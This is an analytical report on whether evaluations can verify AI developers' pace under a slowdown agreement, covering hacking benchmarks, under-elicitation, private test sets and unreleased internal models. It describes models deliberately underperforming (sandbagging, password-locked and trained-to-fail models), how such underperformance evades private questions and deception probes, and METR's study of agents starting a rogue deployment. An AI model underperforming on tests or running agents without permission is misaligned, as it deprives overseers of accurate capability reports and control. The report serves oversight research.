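In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used two tests to measure the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. At the last stage, a full exploit, the attacker can run any code on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack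 on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also report results for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, meaning the best whose parameters anyone can download:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
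| Full exploits | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. The two strongest US models did so in six and seven. One success shows that K3 can carry out the whole attack, but its reliability remains very uncertain, since the true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the testers had stopped after three runs, they would have had a 70% chance of missing the successful one. The average of 17 steps may also overstate progress. TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that the later steps take longer and demand more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

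Refusals do not explain the gap, because the institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards disabled, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Ordinary customers cannot get the US models' safeguards disabled. If the institutes had tested the US models as sold, the models could have scored much lower, even though the developers' own staff could do just as much with them.

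The comparison was less even in other ways. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests on it. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider error range than their estimates for the other models. They call the assessment preliminary.

In its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI warns that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it had not tuned its methods to those models. Some evidence suggests that the underestimate is indeed slight. AISI's main comparison allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short hacking tasks. With 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models as before. But this checks only the effect of the token budget, and a better scaffold could help one company's model much more than another's,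 as it did in Starace's experiment.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for the gap in hacking other than testing effort. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little hacking, and K3 could have learned general skills from them without learning to hack. That would fit K3's strong general scores, but it depends on an unproven allegation. If the explanation is right, the gap is real but is weak evidence of how advanced Moonshot's models are at other work. For the same reason, any slowdown agreement should be cautious about judging a developer's pace from tests in one field.

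The US results show that ExploitBench can detect full exploits when a model can produce them. A gap of 20 to zero is too large for a slight underestimate to explain, so K3 was very probably well behind, though it is harder to say by how many months.

### Why the score does not reveal the reason

Suppose a developer reports 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. It may have used the standard setup because everyone else does, or because its testers had no time to build a better one. It may also have known that its model scores 99.9% with different memory settings and chosen not to report it. The model gives the same answers in all these cases, so readers can't use the score or the transcripts to tell which one happened.

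In this respect, deliberate under-elicitation is harder to catch than sandbagging. Cedar and Oak were trained to fail, and testers with enough access could undo that training. A model in a poor scaffold performs as well as the scaffold allows. A deception probe has nothing to detect because there is no hidden password in the model's weights and no plan to underperform in its reasoning.

Testers can be unsure why a model failed even when they see every step. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A different scaffold might help with planning but not with a lack of hacking skill.

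Honest testers also miss a lot of a model's ability, so a low-effort test is weak evidence of cheating. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon paper, and less on the rest. Starace also cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 papers, which found that the typical paper's evaluation was well behind the frontier of its time.

OpenAI was puzzled by its low ARC-AGI-3 score and wanted a better one, so its researchers read through the failed games and found the fault in the results. Under a slowdown agreement, a developer would welcome a low score, and nobody would have a reason to investigate it. Managers could keep the score low by assigning the engineers who tune scaffolds to other work, without ordering anyone to hide anything, and a rival would find it very hard to prove why they had reassigned them.

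Low testing effort makes a developer appear to slow down only if it tests later models less thoroughly than earlier ones. If every test finds half of a model's time horizon, each score is too low but the doubling time stays the same. Suppose the true horizon of a developer's models doubles every four months, or eightfold in a year. If the developer tests the first model thoroughly but the last one with a budget that finds only 3.1 hours out of every 10.5, as happened with GPT-5.3 Codex, the measured horizon grows only 2.4-fold, and the doubling time appears to be almost ten months. Keeping the budget fixed would have a similar but smaller effect if newer models benefit from larger budgets.

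### Making the effort visible

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of score against budget instead of a single number. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, readers know the tester stopped too early because the budget was too small, which is one kind of under-elicitation. Readers can also use these curves to compare an old model and a new one fairly, at equal budgets over a wide range.

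Such curves need not cost much more than a single expensive test. *Beyond Success Rate* uses one completed run to work out what the agent would have achieved if its budget had run out earlier, so one long run provides the whole curve. This may slightly understate scores at lower budgets, since an agent that knew it had less to spend might have worked differently. At list prices, a full run of The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

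A flat curve is harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on the number of turns, a timeout or poor handling of memory can stop a model from improving even when it has plenty of tokens left. For example, a tester could have spent far more on GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup without learning that the memory settings were the obstacle. A sandbagging model would also have a flat curve.

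The parties to an agreement could therefore set a minimum level of effort that covers the scaffold as well as the budget. They would have to decide whether to measure the budget in tokens or money. AISI gave every model 100 million tokens in The Last Ones, which at list prices cost $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, DeepSeek's model would have had about 70 times as many tokens. The minimum would also have to rise over time, or it would become too low for newer models.

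OpenAI's advice to testers suggests a better minimum, which is the settings that the developer uses in its own products. An agreement could go further and require at least the tools, memory settings and budgets that the developer's staff use for their own research. A company cannot easily call these unreasonable, and inspectors could compare them with records of how staff use the model. The minimum would still not make the testers want to succeed, and an engineer who doesn't want to could spend three weeks on a scaffold and produce a bad one.

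Several independent teams, each with a reason to find a high score, would be more likely to find the right settings than one team. Each score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the highest confirmed score is the one to use. If three teams worked separately and each had an even chance of finding the right settings, all three would miss them only one time in eight. In practice, teams may make the same mistakes if they accept the same defaults. Starace et al. and McFadyen et al. both built their tests on Inspect AI, AISI's free testing software, and used versions of the same basic scaffold. OpenAI says a generic scaffold discarded its models' reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, and that this had also happened on at least one earlier public benchmark.

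Running a positive control on a model of known ability would help too, but the choice of model matters. In Starace's experiment, the scaffold with three roles beat the simplest one on the harder questions for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. A procedure that works well on a Claude model may therefore work badly on a GPT model. The best reference is an earlier model from the same developer that has already scored highly. If the testers cannot reproduce that score, they should not trust a low score for the new model.

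These problems are less serious for ranking developers, but an agreement that limited each developer's pace would need more than a ranking. Starace cites work by Ndzomga, who compared 33 scaffolds and found that changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the order of the models stable.

### When an old model improves

A model's measured ability can keep rising after its developer stops training it. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 under 9 July 2026, with a score of 7.8%. OpenAI published its improved settings on 29 July, less than three weeks later, and by then the unchanged model's score on the public games had almost tripled. Most of the methods that McFadyen and colleagues tried, such as larger budgets and repeated answers, would also work on any stored model.

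A company could therefore fully comply with a ban on training while its scores rose. If the agreement limited capability gains instead, the same company might be in breach without having trained anything. Outsiders could cause the breach, since they build tools for models that anyone can use. The parties would have to decide in advance whether such gains count. Under a fixed ceiling, they would also need to retest old models as methods improve, because a checkpoint that was safely below the ceiling in January might be above it by June.

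Changes in method can also make progress look faster than it was. On ARC Prize's list, OpenAI went from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% with GPT-6 in September, a gain of 92 points in eight weeks. The July score comes from the standard setup, while the September score matches the one from the adapted setup. In the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points, which is still very large. The other 37 points came from the change of setup.

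Testers can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of better testing methods by running the old checkpoint with the new methods. Suppose a model's time horizon was 16 hours in January, and in June the developer reports 40 hours and says only its scaffold has improved. If the January checkpoint also reaches 40 hours in the June scaffold, the developer's explanation holds. If it reaches only 20 hours, most of the gain must have come from a different model.

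## Tests by outsiders and private question sets

CAISI's testing of Chinese models is the closest existing practice to judging a rival's progress from scores. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the US frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI used some private questions and fixed its list of benchmarks before it had any results. These precautions work well against a developer that wants to look stronger than it is, but much less well against one that wants to look weaker.

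### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro and several US models on nine benchmarks in five fields, giving these scores:

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
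| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All fields | Estimated ability | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

CAISI built PortBench itself. The test requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC Prize. "Semi-private" means a few outside parties may have seen the questions.

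DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. V4 Pro scored lower on 13, but usually by only a point or two. From such results, CAISI concluded that on DeepSeek's data V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek more modestly wrote that its model trailed the frontier by about three to six months on reasoning, and that it approached the level of Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, in an internal evaluation of agent tasks.

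CAISI's choice of tests seems to matter more than the fact that an outsider ran them. CAISI and DeepSeek measured the same score on GPQA-Diamond, and the big gaps appeared on benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out. Opus 4.6 led V4 Pro by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, but also by 14 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose questions are public. The difference between two months and eight can therefore be explained without leaked questions. DeepSeek reported mostly on fields where its model was strong, which did not include hacking.

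### From answers to an ability score

To combine the nine benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model succeeds depends only on the difference between them:

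*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of passing. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. Passing a task that most models fail raises a model's estimated ability much more than passing one that every model passes. To estimate V4 Pro's ability, CAISI fitted results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

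CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, at 1260, is 460 points above V4 Pro, at 800, so its odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 60% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

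The 14-fold difference applies to single tasks. Benchmark averages differ by less, partly because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models pass with tasks that both fail. The method also assumes that one number describes a model's ability in every field, which fits V4 Pro rather badly. V4 Pro equalled GPT-5.5 on one set of mathematics problems but solved fewer than half as many hacking challenges.

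### From an ability score to months

To convert an ability score into a lag, the tester looks up when the leading country's models reached the same score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's successive record-holding models and compares the lines.

The statistical error in this step is fairly small. If the US frontier rose from 800 to 1260 in eight months, it gained about 58 points a month, so V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about half a month. But the frontier probably didn't rise evenly. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and came out in February 2026, six months after GPT-5. If it was near the top at the time, US models gained about 200 points in those six months and another 260 in less than three. A lag in months therefore depends on how fast the top US scores were rising in the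 range being compared.

The choice of index and method matters more than the statistical error. In July, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured the lag of Kimi K3 in several ways. One was to find the two US models with scores just above and just below K3's and count back to their releases. Another was to compare trend lines. The blogger did this on the Artificial Analysis Index, which mostly rewards agent work and coding, and on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory:

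| Index | Lag behind the nearest US models | Lag between trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

So the same model was between one and six months behind. These figures all measure how much earlier the US reached K3's level of ability. Scaling01, by contrast, forecast how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's best US model, and put it at 11 months for Claude Mythos Preview.

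Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. Elsewhere it found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The two estimates differ when progress comes in jumps, because the four-month figure counts back to an actual release while the seven-month figure assumes an average pace.

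### What a lag says about a change of pace

Parties to a slowdown agreement might want to watch such a lag over time, but it can take months to reflect a slowdown by the leading developers. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind US developers, who halve their pace today. If Chinese developers keep going at the old pace, they will spend the next eight months passing levels that US models reached before the slowdown, so the lag will stay at eight months for that period and start to shrink only afterward.

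A Chinese slowdown would show sooner. If Chinese developers halved their pace, their lag would grow by half a month every month, from eight months to 10 after four months and to 12 after eight. But a rise from eight months to 12 would be weak evidence that anyone was holding back, because the lag has varied by that much with no agreement to slow down in force. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

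The difference in ability points reacts faster because it begins to close as soon as the leader slows. But it doesn't show which side changed, so it is better to watch each side's own curve. All these studies compare released models, and unreleased models could be further apart or closer together.

### GLM-5.2 and its developer's claims

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that the model was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about level in hacking with Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

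The scores on the public and private software benchmarks were:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by six points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. It trails Opus 4.8 by six points on the public test but leads it by 17 on the private one. Z.ai and Anthropic may both have tuned their models to the public test, or GPT-5.5 may be very good at the kind of work PortBench contains. A single private benchmark can't separate these explanations, but several in the same field, written by different people, might.

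The overall lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but some of that fall could come from a change in the benchmarks, so it does not prove that Chinese developers were catching up. By July, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a public test. ARC-AGI-2 had been the only one of the nine benchmarks to test abstract reasoning, so it may have carried up to a fifth of the weight.

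CAISI's earlier work is even harder to connect. Its December 2025 study of Kimi K2 Thinking used eight benchmarks, only four of which were among the nine used in May, and did not give a lag in months. Item response theory can link such studies through models tested on both the old and new benchmarks, but the link's reliability depends on the amount of overlap.

Developers still report near-parity from their own tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a DeepSeek report from September, lists the model's score on the coding benchmark Deep-SWE as 74.2%, compared with 74.0% for Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its predecessor scored 54.4%. This is a large gain in one field, and PortBench would be a natural way to check how far it carries over to others.

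### What private questions protect against

Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination and also makes it harder to tune a model to the test. A developer can train a model on thousands of exercises that resemble a public benchmark without copying any of its questions. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this as a cycle, in which developers raise their scores on each new benchmark until it is saturated and then lose interest in it. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) suspects from the brittleness of Moonshot's K3 that tuning to benchmarks harmed its performance elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, and offers this as an impression.

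According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the best open models are eight to ten months behind the best closed ones on private benchmarks, and public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the older scores came from the developers, and several of the "private" question sets were not fully private. The private and public groups also contained different benchmarks, so some of the difference between their results may come from the kind of task.

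The dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, showed that one developer can have access to a question set that is kept private from others. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Few people then knew that OpenAI had paid for the set and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI and said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the rest. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. OpenAI's earlier result came from a different version of o3 with more computing power, so the drop does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but rivals had no way to rule that out.

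Keeping questions secret does not prevent selective reporting, because a developer can still see its score and decide whether to publish it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. A developer that wants to look slow could publish the lowest score instead.

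Developers can also choose which fields their published results cover. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent. None tested hacking, biology or long documents, and few tested serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

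Testers can remedy this by choosing the tests before they see any results, as CAISI says it did for V4 Pro. They also have to decide beforehand whether to publish, or they can drop a whole study whose result is unwelcome.

### Whether a rival could trust the tester

A Chinese developer has good grounds for objecting to CAISI's figures. It can't inspect PortBench, so it can't tell whether the tasks are fair or the grading is correct. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the US government gains prestige when Chinese models look weak. Even without dishonesty, CAISI could produce a low score by running the Chinese models in a setup that suits them less.

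Most of the first objection can be answered. Seven of the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro study are public, as are the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun those seven tests, including the hacking challenges, where V4 Pro did worst. ARC Prize, not CAISI, controls the eighth, ARC-AGI-2. Only the PortBench result requires trusting CAISI alone, and PortBench counted for at most a tenth of the total under equal weighting.

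CAISI can answer the charge of a poor setup by pointing out that it used the developers' recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, and Z.ai's on both that test and a mathematics competition. For GLM-5.2 it used Z.ai's own mathematics prompt, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower. These checks work well for questions with short answers, but they do not cover the software that runs a model as an agent. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified using its own software, while CAISI got 74% with a generic agent. Opus 4.6 scored only about two points lower in CAISI's report than in DeepSeek's. The difference between the two drops could be chance, but the generic agent may have lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's.

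Other testers' results make deliberate bias by CAISI less likely. Clark reports that the UK's AISI found GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6 on a set of 70 narrow hacking tests, the same match that CAISI found. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Britain is a US ally, though, so these results might not do much to reassure Beijing. CAISI has also published findings favorable to Chinese developers. For example, it found that V4 Pro cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability.

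Political control over what CAISI publishes is a more serious weakness than its choice of tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in June 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out about a month later. In August a Democratic congressman, Khanna (2026), wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the administration had removed one head of CAISI after four days and that the next had resigned after three months. He also complained that CAISI no longer published results on censorship in Chinese models, which it had included in its study of Kimi K2 Thinking. A rival that reads only the reports a government chooses to release can't know what the unreleased ones contain.

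A slowdown agreement would give testers more reason to look for high scores. Today a US agency might be content with a low score for a Chinese model. If a high score could prove a breach, the same agency would want to elicit the model's full capability by finding the best prompts and tools for it. Each side could then test the other's models with its own secret questions. The accused developer could still reply that the questions were easy or the grading wrong, so the accuser would have to show a neutral party the tasks and the completed work, and could not use those tasks again.

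### Why secret questions do little against low scores

A developer can lower a model's score on a private test without knowing anything about the questions, because the model only has to give wrong answers. Raising a score dishonestly requires some knowledge of the questions. If a model could pass 78% of a private test and its developer wants it to score 44%, the model has to fail a little over four in ten of the tasks it could have passed, and it can do this with tasks it has never seen. The password-locked models of van der Weij and colleagues did much the same on benchmarks outside their training data.

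Keeping questions private still makes some forms of deliberate underperformance harder. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to fail them without weakening it elsewhere. A developer that doesn't know them has to make the model hold back across a whole field or teach it to recognise tests in general. If a developer lowered its scores only on public benchmarks, its model would also do suspiciously better on a private one, whereas testers usually look for models that do worse on private tests.

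Item response theory provides another check because it predicts which tasks a model should fail. A model with an ability of 800 should pass about 91% of tasks with a difficulty of 400 and about 24% of those with a difficulty of 1000. If it fails half of the easier tasks but still passes a quarter of the harder ones, something is wrong. This check would catch a model that fails at random, but probably not one like Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model. It can't catch an old checkpoint, because the checkpoint's failures match the theory's predictions.

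CAISI has had an easier task than the inspectors of a slowdown agreement would have. DeepSeek and Z.ai wanted high scores, and they published their models' weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own machines for as long as it liked. UK AISI and CAISI could run fewer tests of K3's hacking ability because Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights. A developer trying to look slow would have no reason to publish the weights of its best model.

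### How secret questions leak

Whoever runs the computers hosting a model can see the questions it is tested on. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and tested them on its own servers, so their developers did not see the questions. It tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so PortBench's tasks passed through machines outside its control. There is no sign that anyone kept or used the tasks, but if they leaked, they would be more likely to reach US companies than Chinese ones, and a Chinese critic could fairly raise this.

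Scores also reveal information about a private test's questions. A developer that submits many variants to the same test and keeps the ones that do best gradually fits its models to questions it has never read. This happens faster when testers reuse a set more often or report results more precisely. Reporting only whether a model has passed a threshold would slow this fitting, but the other parties would learn much less about the developer's pace.

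Even a modest leak from a private question set can make a developer's pace seem to change when it hasn't. If one task in five reaches a model's training data and the model then gets all of those right, a true score of 44% becomes 55%. An honest developer could seem to be speeding up, then seem to slow down when the testers replaced the leaked set with a fresh one. To separate a leak from real progress, testers can keep back part of the set, use it rarely, and compare the model's scores on the two parts. If the model does much better on the questions used more often, they have probably leaked.

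Under an agreement, the most important models to test would be unreleased ones on the developer's own servers. Inspectors would have to either bring their questions to those servers or persuade the developer to let the weights be moved elsewhere. If they bring the questions, they should assume that the developer has read them, so each private question can give a reliable result only about once per company.

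## Models in internal use that published scores leave out

Most published scores describe models that people outside the company can use. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff began working with Claude Mythos Preview, a model much more capable than anything the company had released. The public learned of the model from a leak a month later and saw its scores six weeks after staff began using it. Even though nobody had tampered with a test, anyone comparing published scores in March would have underestimated Anthropic's capabilities.

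### How releasing less looks like slowing down

The simplest way for a developer to look slow is to keep its best model for its own staff. Its published scores then stay flat because it releases no new ones, as during Anthropic's current pause on general releases.

A developer can also release a smaller model distilled from its best one, meaning that the small model is trained on the large one's outputs. Developers usually do this because the small model is much cheaper to run. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects companies to train a large model, never release it, and distil it into the cheaper models they sell. As with an old checkpoint, a test for sandbagging would find nothing wrong with the small model.

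Outside testers may also receive an outdated version. Thorough testing takes weeks, so developers have an ordinary reason to hand over a model before it is finished. METR measured Mythos Preview's time horizon on an early version. Most scores in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and safety, come from the final version.

Sometimes a developer gives the public its best model with some abilities blocked. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that stop it from doing high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

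A growing delay between internal use and release makes a developer's progress look slower than it is, while a steady delay doesn't, because it shifts every score later by the same amount. Suppose a developer's internal time horizon doubles every four months, and the wait before release grows from one month to five over a year. The newest public model at the end of the year is then only eight months of progress ahead of the newest one at the start. The public sees a fourfold gain instead of an eightfold one, and a doubling time of six months instead of four. Distillation likewise makes a developer look slower only if the gap between the large model and the small one widens.

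### The timeline of Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a frontier model in use before its release. The last column of the table shows how much a time horizon would grow over the same wait if it doubled every four months, which Favaro and Clark estimate is the recent pace.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since first internal use | Growth in time horizon over that wait |
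|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff get the first early version | 24 February | 0 | none |
| METR tests an early version | March | 5 to 35 | up to 1.2 times |
| A leak reveals the model | 26 March | 30 | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic announces it, for selected partners only | 7 April | 42 | 1.3 times |
| METR publishes its time horizon | 8 May | 73 | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public | 9 June | 105 | 1.8 times |

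The first date comes from the system card, where Anthropic also reports that early signs during training suggested a very capable model. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behaviour before giving staff wide access. At least some of the ability therefore existed before 24 February, so the delays in the table are minimums.

Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, where Fortune (2026) found it. The company then confirmed that it was testing a model more capable than any it had released, and called it "a step change". These disclosures told the public about the model 12 days before Anthropic announced it, but included no scores.

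METR finished its test of Mythos Preview in March and published the result in May, five to ten weeks later. Readers who relied on METR's chart waited longer than readers of the system card. For most internal models they would wait until release, because METR describes the chart as covering public models. METR included Mythos Preview even though only Anthropic's partners could use it.

Nothing in the published record would have made a rival suspicious in March. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so six weeks without a new score was normal. Its February risk report discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6. Under the company's safety policy, these reports cover an internal model only when Anthropic judges that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview described the model as significantly more capable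 than Opus 4.6, with gains above the previous trend.

Even after the system card appeared, outsiders could only guess at the model's time horizon. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* roughly estimated it at 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6. METR later put it at at least 16 hours. Estimates for one model that differ by a factor of five are little use for judging a company's pace.

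The 105 days measure how long the public waited for a model of this class, because Mythos Preview stayed restricted and Fable 5 was a newer model. By 9 June, Anthropic's staff may have had an even better model.

Anthropic had good reasons to hold Mythos Preview back. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first, though it noted that its safety policy did not require holding the model back. According to The Decoder, the leaked drafts also described the model as very expensive to serve and said Anthropic would make it much more efficient before any general release. A developer that wanted to hide its progress could give the same two reasons, and they might well be true.

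Long waits before release are not new. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, according to Field and colleagues. Time horizons were then doubling about every seven months, so a six-month wait corresponded to a 1.8-fold gain, the same as in the 105 days before Fable 5. If an agreement gave developers a fixed number of days before they had to disclose a model, they could hide more progress as development sped up.

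### METR's first test of internal models

The main attempt to examine internal models across the industry is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write as they work. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report 64 days later, on 19 May.

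METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down.

METR tested the agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents did best where progress was easy to check, and were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. The tests covered models that the companies chose to share, including some that were not on sale, so the results were better evidence of frontier capabilities than a public leaderboard.

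METR also thinks that assessing a company periodically is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing a single model at release. Periodic testing is also better for judging whether a developer has slowed down, because tests run every few months continue through a pause in releases, when testing only at release would produce no results.

However, METR had to rely on the companies to say which of their models was best, and a company that wanted to look slow could offer its second best. Even an honest company's answer would depend on the date. Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview eight days after the assessment window opened, so the company's best internal model on 16 February was probably not its best on 16 March. The parties to an agreement would have to decide whether a checkpoint still in training counts, and from what date.

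According to METR, the companies could leave the pilot for any reason at any point before approving the use of their non-public information, and METR would not disclose that they had left. This would be a serious weakness in a slowdown agreement. In Milgrom's argument about disclosure, buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide, but they can do this only if they know which seller is silent. The report names four participants, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR found.

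Participants could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A figure on how fast one company's models were improving might not meet that standard, even though it is what a rival would want to know. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

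METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment. Still, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and they saw a draft a week before publication only as notice.

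METR still depends on developers' cooperation for ordinary model tests. It produced 12 of the 15 evaluation reports listed on its website in partnership with the developer. The three it produced without the developer's involvement were all on Chinese models whose weights anyone could download. The list has no reports between the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and the one on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, a period that includes the whole Mythos Preview timeline.

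### What changed in the second exercise

METR's next exercise examined a single company in much more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. This time, METR asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and whether the company's models were improving faster, which is closer to what people checking a slowdown agreement need to know.

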